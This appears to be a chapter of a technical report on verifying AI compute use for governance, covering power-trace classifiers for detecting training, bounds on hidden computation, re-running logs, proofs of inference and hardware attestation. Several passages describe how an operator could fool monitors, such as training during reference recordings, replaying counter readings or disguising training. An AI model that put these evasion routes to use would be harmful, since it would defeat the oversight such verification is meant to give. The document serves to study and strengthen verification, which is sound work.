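Average power is a poor guide to what kind of work a chip is doing. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and more simultaneous requests raise a chip's power draw only until it nears the chip's limit. After that, additional work takes longer instead of drawing more power, so a busy inference server can draw as much as a training run. Rahman and Tajdari checked another average, the number of operations a chip does per byte it fetches. On one type of chip, they tried 286 configurations of work other than training, and 101 fell within the range for training. An observer therefore has to look at how the power changes over time.

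### Thousands of chips in step

A single chip training a model never has to wait for other chips, but large training runs divide the data among thousands of them. These chips all compute for a while, then exchange results before any can continue. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the exchange needs much less power than the computing, so the power of the whole group rises and falls with every step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second, and this happens every few seconds.

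The length of the cycle depends on the model and the hardware. Ko and Zhu, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), put it near one second, with computing taking up 55–80% of that time. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports measurements from a smaller case, in which eight servers trained a model with 70 billion parameters. Their power draw formed a square wave and dropped on all eight servers at the same time.

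The rhythm of training is faint in a single chip's power draw. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) trained a model on one card that drew about 370 watts, and the training cycle changed the card's power draw by only about 0.4%.

Power draw during inference usually has no regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. But when Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests tended to start and finish together, and the pattern of power draw repeated with each new batch. A regular pattern is therefore good evidence of training only if the observer knows something about how the facility handles requests.

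### Three places to take the reading

Four studies from 2026 tried to recognise training from these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chip's built-in counters, including those for power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Tom Kimpson made much longer recordings of an H200 with the same kind of probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He also worked with Baker and Graham to simulate a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre.

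| Study | Reading | Samples per second | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on the chip | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cable | 10 million | 930 traces of five seconds |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current in one chip's power cable | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | 20 | Traces of five minutes |

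The counters are convenient because they don't slow the chip or reveal the model or its data. But the verifier receives their readings through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that some protected hardware guarantees the readings. To check the counters, they plugged a desktop computer into a meter at the wall. During ordinary work, each additional watt on the chip's counter corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall.

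A verifier can own the current probe, but someone has to install it beside the chip and guard it. The probes in these experiments responded only to changes in current faster than 34 cycles a second, so they could not measure average power. A "quiet" phase in their readings is one in which the current fluctuates less.

One meter could watch an entire building, but it adds together everything inside, including chips that are doing unrelated work.

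### Recognising training from labelled examples

Rahman and Tajdari collected power readings from 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 numbers, such as average power and how regularly the power repeated. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On runs it had not been fitted to, the forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly classified 98.9% of training windows and misclassified 3.06% of the others as training.

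That error rate, though low for an experiment, is high for continuous monitoring. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an honest chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. If one of a thousand chips were secretly training and a verifier checked one window from each, the forest would flag about 31 honest chips and probably the one that was training, so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. A verifier could raise the threshold or wait for several suspicious windows in a row, but might then miss short periods of training.

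Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the current alone is enough. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters doing inference and three ordinary kinds of training, ten times each, which gave 680 traces. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, random number generation and an idle chip. Their forest classifier first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It used 30 features of each trace, none of which depended on the size of the current.

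The forest chose correctly among the three answers for 97% of traces from models it had not been fitted to. Always answering "training" would have been right for about 55%. The update was the most recognisable part of training, because the current fluctuated less and more slowly. A cheaper instrument might do nearly as well, since accuracy was still 94.6% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 samples a second.

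The researchers set up inference to resemble training as closely as possible. Each model read same-sized batches of text in both cases, so the classifier could not rely on differences in batch size or text length. However, the models only read prompts, while a large part of a real inference server's work is generating text. Every training trace also contained at least one complete update. If a training step lasted much longer than five seconds, many five-second traces would contain no update.

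In some of the tests, deliberate disguise made training harder to detect.

### New chips and new workloads

A verifier would want to fit a classifier once and then use it on other types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out each of nine chip types in turn and fitting their forest to the other eight. The forest was always right for eight of the left-out types, and right more than 99% of the time for the other. A forest fitted to a single type of consumer card did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. Having varied examples therefore seems to matter more than having examples from the particular chip being tested. All nine types came from NVIDIA, and no experiment used more than eight chips together.

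Gargiulo and Kulp used only one chip, so their classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar models doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar hardware. Kimpson's recordings are a partial test of whether it works on unfamiliar workloads. They were made with the same type of chip and probe, but with a slower digitiser and a much smaller model, which had 168 million parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier, one fitted to the 930 ordinary traces and the other to a larger set. On Kimpson's recordings of a model reading prompts, the first version misclassified 2.4% of windows as training, and the second misclassified all of them as training.

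Prompt reading was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, so this was an ordinary case. Differences in equipment may explain part of the failure, so Kimpson also recorded 300 new traces on the same chip and probe, following the published design, and fitted another classifier to them. That classifier also flagged every window of prompt reading. A verifier could not have predicted this from a classifier's score on its original data.

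### Checking for work that the operator did not declare

A verifier doesn't need to collect examples of training if the operator declares what a chip will run. The verifier records the chip's power draw during that work, then looks for anything that doesn't match. Kimpson tested this approach with token generation, prompt reading and idling as the declared activities.

The method is an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the recorded windows at random values of random features. A window that takes only a few divisions to separate from the rest is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of declared work, then used separate recordings to set a threshold that only 5% of declared windows would exceed. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

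On the test day, the chip ran inference with 192 episodes of training hidden in it, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson left out four that ran into the end of a recording. The monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and Kimpson counted these as detected only where the alarm was mostly off between episodes.

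The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip spent only about half an hour of that time generating tokens and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms during token generation, but half an hour is so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading, so the false alarm rate on new recordings of it is unknown.

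### How a bad reference recording makes the check fail

The check depends on both the recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some declared work out of one or both sets.

| Forest fitted to | Threshold set on | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompt reading, idling | Generation, idling | All 188 episodes found | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
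| Generation | Generation | 164 of 188 episodes began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generation | Generation, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second case, the monitor classified idling as undeclared work. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

In the third case, the monitor failed silently. The forest had no examples of idling, so it gave idle windows very high scores. These windows made up half of the recordings used to set the threshold, so the threshold rose until most of them passed. Nearly all training then passed too, and a verifier would have seen only that the monitor never raised an alarm. An operator can cause the same kind of failure by training a model while the verifier is making the reference recordings.

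A verifier can test for silent failure by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, and the one that failed silently flagged 0.17%. Passing this test gives only limited reassurance, because a monitor that detects ordinary training may still miss training that looks more like the declared work. The verifier therefore also has to make sure nobody trains a model during the reference recordings.

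Recording on a single day is risky too. A reference that Kimpson fitted to about four minutes of token generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run but 29% of token generation from other days. A larger reference covering several days was much more stable. The experiment used one small model on one chip, whereas an operator who serves many models would have to declare and record all of them.

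### Following one rhythm through a data centre

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the cycle of a large training run in the power draw of a whole facility. The main difficulty is that the cycle's length varies. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the entire run for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency can therefore miss the signal.

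They used a method that engineers had developed for following the sound of a vessel in sonar recordings. It divides a five-minute trace into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, in steps of 1/16. The contrast *L* is the logarithm of that strength relative to the median in the frame. The method then looks for the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, and charges one point for every step in frequency. With *N* frames, and with *k*ⱼ for the frequency step in frame *j*, the score is

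*V* = (1/*N*) max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ].

A short example with invented contrasts shows how this works.

| Frame | 0.875 Hz | 0.9375 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The best fixed frequency is 0.9375 Hz, with a total of 5.8. A path that starts at 0.875 Hz and then moves up one step totals 8.3, minus a penalty of 1 for the move, which leaves 7.3. Dividing by three frames gives a score of about 2.4. Inference can produce strong fluctuations too, but they appear at scattered frequencies, so a path that follows them incurs large penalties.

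With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the method detected every undisguised training run when the cycle was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs, but only 23% when the cycle drifted by 0.4 Hz. Two meter readings a second were enough if each averaged the power over no more than half a second, but averaging over a full second removed most of the signal.

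A 1% false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day if each five-minute window is judged separately. Kimpson and colleagues combined each day's windows into one decision, which cut false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run.

All these figures depend on the simulation. The training signal follows Ko and Zhu's model, which uses published measurements, but nobody outside the industry has power records from a full data centre to test it against. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the inference signal. They deliberately gave it more power than the training signal in the relevant frequencies, which makes the test harder. But they also gave the main workload 90% of the facility's variable power, and a run that shared a building with many other large jobs might be harder to find.

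### Other work with the same rhythm

The method detects a steady cycle, which other work can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues fitted three classifiers to simulated training and inference, then gave them five kinds of load that train no model:

- a program that goes through every step of training and then discards the update
- a program that does the forward and backward passes without an update
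- a non-AI program that alternates between heavy and light work
- a power controller that switches up and down at regular intervals
- inference on requests that arrive in regular waves

All three classifiers labelled each of these five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. Kimpson and colleagues built the first three by reusing or slightly altering their simulated training signal, so it is unsurprising that the classifiers mistook them for training. The other two were not built from that signal, so they are better evidence that the classifiers respond to rhythm in general.

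Some real equipment behaves similarly. The power-management circuit on the card that Kimpson and colleagues measured produced its own fluctuation, at about 0.4 cycles a second, whenever the load varied. They also expect regular cycles from servers that only read prompts, and from jobs that evaluate a model on a large batch of questions. A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms to ignore for each building, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, but would then also ignore any training run that shared one of those frequencies.

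Kimpson's check for undeclared work has a different problem with non-AI programs, which is that it gives them about the same scores as training. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran some of these programs. The alarms were correct, because nobody had declared the programs, but an inspector couldn't tell from the size of the score whether the undeclared work was training. A classifier fitted to labelled examples of the same programs raised no alarms. A verifier can check either whether the chip is training a model or whether it is running what the operator declared, and an honest operator who runs an unplanned sorting job will set off an alarm only under the second check.

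### What a match establishes

These classifiers avoid the weakness of Putnam's mapping, which he built after the rock's run was over. Researchers fix the classifier before they see the test traces, so its answers can be wrong, and the error rates measure how often. A good score is evidence that a trace belongs to one of the classes in the examples, but this assumes that the chip was doing something of a kind the examples covered, much as Moore's observer had to assume a limit on the machine's size.

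The result also doesn't show which model is running, what the model is learning, or how much other computation could fit within the same power reading. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% comes from models that the classifier had not seen, so it reflects what training has in common across many models rather than what distinguishes one model from another. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* investigates a narrower class, the training of large language models, which it compares with their inference and with the training of an older language model and an image classifier.

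Even "training" can be too specific a description of what the check detects. Kimpson ran a program on the H200 that did all the work of training and then threw away every update. The check flagged all of it, just as it flagged real training. Kimpson and colleagues argue that a better classifier would not help, because any decision based on a power trace depends only on that trace. If two programs produce the same traces equally often, every possible detector will flag them equally often. Such programs are like the three-state and six-state counters, which nobody could tell apart by pressing keys. To find out whether the chip has trained a model, someone has to learn what happened to the new weights.

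Other emissions can reveal more about the program. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) showed that the magnetic field around a chip's power cable can reveal a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. More recently, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered architectures from the electromagnetic emissions of five consumer graphics cards. They divided the signal into layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy. An architecture identifies a program much more specifically than the word "inference" does, but it doesn't include the weights, which are the numbers that the chip multiplies. A model that answers medical questions and one that writes advertisements can have the same layers and differ only in their weights.

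## What a power reading leaves open and what the operator's cooperation adds

Recognising training is not enough to enforce a limit on its size. The United States, for example, temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A verifier with a meter on the power supply can't check such a threshold by converting energy into operations, because the energy per operation varies.

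### Why watts do not count operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀.

A chip's power draw is the number of operations it does per second times the energy each one takes, plus overhead such as leakage and cooling. Suppose one chip does 10¹⁴ operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and another does 2 × 10¹⁴ a second at 1 picojoule each. Ignoring overhead, both draw 200 watts. After an hour, the meter shows 0.2 kilowatt-hours for either chip, although the second has done twice as many operations.

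The energy per operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves, where the chip stores them and the supply voltage. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip for data centres, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation for the same kind of calculation. The format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of about 13.5, while the numbers themselves changed it by a factor of almost two. The operator controls all four of these conditions, which an outside meter does not measure.

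Different computations can draw the same power, so a verifier can at best work out a range of computations that fit the reading. A better meter would not remove this ambiguity, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. A longer recording would not remove it either, because it averages out noise but not the uncertainty in *r*.

### How much undeclared work could fit

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power trace can't exclude. They express it as a share of the machine's declared capacity, which is the number of operations it could do in the same period using the declared number format. Two limits determine β. Undeclared work takes energy, which has to fit within the uncertainty about what the declared work used. It also takes machine time, which has to fit within what the declared work left free. If the declared work fills a fraction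 *h* of the capacity,

β(*h*) = min [ *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*ᵤ + Δ*P*₀/(*r*ᵤ*F*ₘ), (1 − *h*)γ ].

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energies per declared operation, *r*ᵤ is the lowest energy per undeclared operation, and Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. *F*ₘ is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and γ is the ratio of its top speed in the undeclared format to *F*ₘ.

For an A100 whose declared work uses a 16-bit format, *r*₁ is 1.10 picojoules, *r*₂ is 2.19, *r*ᵤ is 0.51, Δ*P*₀ is 41.2 watts, *F*ₘ is 312 trillion operations per second and γ is 2. The energy limit is then about 2.14*h* + 0.26, and the time limit is 2 − 2*h*. The smaller of the two limits is largest where they are equal, which gives β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the chip is faster in some formats than in the declared one.

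The bound of 1.16 assumes that every unknown takes its worst value at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. Tests on a second A100 showed that at least 0.41 is physically possible, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too large for anyone to enforce a limit with a meter alone.

The verifier can reduce β by learning or assuming more. Each row here keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

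| Added condition | β at worst |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Undeclared operations take at least as much energy as those in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The β of 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for determining it is ready to use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. They also assumed that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they consider for chips from different makers, would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

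The third row depends on an assumption about what an operator would want to hide, which no measurement of the declared work can test. The figure of 0.059 is therefore the result for one set of favourable conditions, not a general guarantee. If the same share applied to 10,000 chips, it would equal the full declared capacity of 590 of them. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the bound beyond one chip, and they took their readings in a laboratory from the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the supply cable would also measure power lost in conversion and some of the power used for cooling, which would widen the range.

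### Three claims about a declared computation

Every value of β assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. To check this, the verifier needs records, proofs or access that only the operator can provide. These can support three different claims:

- **Result:** the declared result follows from the declared steps.
- **Device:** this device carried out those steps.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else ran.

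Suppose the brass counter's operator declares that someone pressed 1101 and the lamp ended on. Anyone with the counter's table can confirm that 1101 should leave the lamp on. But the operator could have worked that out on paper without turning the wheel. Even evidence that the wheel turned would not show that it was the only wheel in the box.

The result claim is about an abstract computation, and a verifier can check it without knowing anything about the machine. The device claim is about implementation. The exclusivity claim is the hardest to support, because it covers everything the operator didn't declare.

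### Re-running logged work

The most direct check is to do some of the declared work again. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for rival countries that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that enter and leave the AI servers.
2. The verifier receives only a signed hash of each record, a short string of digits that would almost certainly be different if the record were. The operator keeps the record itself.
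3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records into computers that have no connection to the outside.
4. Those computers check the records against the hashes, run the work again and compare the results. Only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand leaves the room.

The operator has to commit to every record before knowing which ones the verifier will pick. If one record in a thousand is false, a verifier who re-runs 3,000 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The verifier therefore needs to repeat only a small part of the work. Cankaya aims for a total cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built the design yet.

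The comparison needs care because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine rounds every sum to three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. If the verifier accepts small differences for this reason, an operator may be able to use them to hide information or small changes to the software.

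*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces most of these differences to the conditions of the run rather than to chance. Two runs matched in every bit if they used the same type of chip, software, number format, number of requests processed at once and division of the model among chips, except where a few routines added results in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions stay the same while a model is in service, so the operator only has to log one extra number, the number of requests in each pass through the model. An earlier solution forced the same order of addition for any number of requests, which slowed inference by about 20%.

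The verifier doesn't need the operator's model of chip to reproduce its rounding errors. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The paper treats rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software that produced a result. The fingerprint can help check a declaration that is already tied to a particular machine. It can't prove by itself that a particular chip produced the result, because the program gives the same bits without the chip.

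Re-running therefore mainly supports the result claim. The network recorders add evidence about the device, because they show that a particular answer left a particular server at a particular time. This requires both sides to trust the cabling, and Cankaya assumes that sensors, cameras or guards monitor it continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls the mutually trusted computing infrastructure that re-running requires "a tall order".

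### Logging a training run

Repeating an entire training run to verify it would double the computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes that the trainer save the model's weights at intervals and list the data used in each interval. The trainer also signs the data and can publish a timestamped signature of the whole record. The verifier then chooses some intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that it leads to the next saved copy.

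For example, suppose a model has one weight *w*, and each training step adds 0.2(*x* − *w*) to it, where *x* is the next data point. If the weight starts at 1.00, the data points 5 and 3 change it to 1.80 and then 2.04. A verifier can start from 1.80 and check the second step without repeating the first.

The scheme assumes that it is hard to run training backwards and invent a plausible history for a finished model. Doing so is easy for the model with one weight but much harder for a large network. The storage and computation required depend on how often the trainer saves the weights and how much of the training the verifier repeats. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes 16 gigabytes per copy, so a thousand copies take 16 terabytes. Repeating 1% of the intervals takes about 1% of the original computation.

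*Proof-of-Learning* was meant to show that someone had spent the computation needed to train a model. Later researchers found ways to produce false training records with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resisting such forgeries and making the method practical for large models as unsolved problems. Even a genuine record doesn't show which chips did the training. It also covers only the run that the trainer chose to log, so it provides no evidence for the exclusivity claim.

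### Proofs that hide the model

A company that keeps its weights secret may not want anyone else to rerun its calculations. It can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

Suppose an operator multiplies two tables of numbers and reports the product *C*:

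| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *C* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks two numbers at random, say 1 and 2. Multiplying *B* by this pair gives 17 and 23, and multiplying *A* by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying *C* by the original pair should give the same two numbers, and it does. If the operator had written 51 instead of 50 in *C*, the last number would have been 145 instead of 143. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion. A wrong table can pass by luck, but this is very unlikely if the verifier chooses from a large enough range of numbers.

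Proofs of inference rely on more elaborate random checks of this general kind. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. For each reply, the provider's software goes through the model's calculations and produces a proof that they follow from the committed weights. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system from the same month. Both systems produce their proofs on a single graphics card.

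| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes | 141 megabytes |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
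| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The comparison with inference uses a different baseline for each system, a widely used inference program on eight chips for FlashProve and Solberg's own software for Sable. At public prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Proving times have fallen quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the model that FlashProve uses. FlashProve proves that many in about nine seconds.

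Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs every step to have one exact answer. That version can produce different text from the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B produced the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the change seems to have little effect on ability. But because the text can differ, a provider that wants to prove all of its replies has to serve the whole-number version.

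*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations that the provider's ordinary software performed. This gives a weaker guarantee, which at the default settings covers only replies in which at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to one-tenth would raise the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073. Sampling can be very fast if the verifier accepts less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate values of a run took 5.8 milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, for which an older kind of full proof took 388 seconds.

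Someone who accepts a full proof has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the provider or the maker of its chips. FlashProve includes a second, slower checking program, written in the proof assistant Lean, and a proof that this program accepts only the statements the paper's theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every test proof. Anthropic still warns that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code may not match in every detail.

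A proof strongly supports the result claim but is almost no evidence for the device claim. Song explains that it is about whether the provider has a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". The provider could have produced that record after sending the reply, though Song points out that this would save no computation. A proof may therefore satisfy a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it doesn't help an inspector who wants to know what a certain chip was doing at noon.

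Proofs of training are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper instead proposes proving how well the finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Such a proof can confirm that a model is as good as its maker says, but not how or where the maker trained it.

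### Signatures from the hardware

Attestation is the only one of these methods that directly addresses the device claim. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts a protected session, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash with its key. The signed record can also include hashes of the input and output.
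4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the software's hash against that of an approved version.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to a model that scores grant applications. Anyone with the signed record can check that the computer loaded the approved model and scoring rules, that it read the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterwards.

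According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, modern processors and some AI chips already offer attestation. The chip signs a short record, which takes almost no computation compared with proving every step. Most of the expense comes from designing and protecting the hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years.

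The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's built-in software and the secrecy of the key. Someone who extracted the key could sign false records on another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. Cankaya avoids any chip that both sides must trust, because countries may suspect that a rival's government can influence its chipmakers.

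If the hardware is sound, attestation shows that a chip with a particular key loaded particular software. This supports the result claim only as far as that software does what the verifier thinks it does. It can support the exclusivity claim for that chip, but not for undeclared chips, if the approved software prevents other programs from running.

### When a reading might be a replay

Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent the readings from a chip's own counters, or replay those from an earlier, permitted job, because the readings reach the verifier through the operator's software. The verifier receives only a list of numbers, which doesn't show when they were recorded. A better classifier can't detect a replay, because the replayed readings are genuine measurements from a different period.

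A signature from the operator doesn't help either, since it only shows who sent the list. For a signature to show that the readings are genuine, protected hardware would have to take the measurements itself and sign them together with something the operator couldn't have known in advance, such as a random number the verifier had just sent. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring software needed for trustworthy counters don't exist yet.

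Readings from the verifier's own current probe don't pass through the operator's chip or software. They tell the verifier how much current flowed through a particular cable at a particular time. If the operator declares that a chip was training at noon and the probe shows it was idle, the declaration is false. If the probe shows the expected pattern, that is evidence for the declaration, although other programs may produce the same pattern.

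The operator also has to let the verifier install and guard the probe, probably with continuous monitoring on site, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. The reference recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* require temporary access to the operator's hardware.

### Accounting for the remaining time

To support the exclusivity claim, a verifier has to account for all the computing that the operator's chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for doing this called compute accounting. Inspectors first establish how many chips there are. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and the verifier confirms as much of the register as possible. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited training run.

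A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 690,000, the remaining 30,000 are not enough for a training run that needs 200,000. But ten sites with the same gap would have 300,000 between them, which could be enough if they trained one model together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

The work declared for an hour on the register may also use only part of the chip's capacity. A chip that generates text for one user leaves its arithmetic units idle almost all the time, so confirming that it generated the text doesn't show that it could do nothing else. Re-running the declared work can confirm that it follows from the logged inputs and measure how much energy it should take. Comparing that energy with the power meter's reading then gives an upper limit on how much else could have run.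 On the A100, that limit was 0.34 of the declared capacity if the verifier also knew the clock speed.

Other measures restrict what undeclared work could achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that records hashes of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The device makes it harder to send out the results of undeclared work unnoticed, though it doesn't directly prevent the work. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slower connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. The verifier would need to inspect the cables to check this limit, but wouldn't need to inspect the code.
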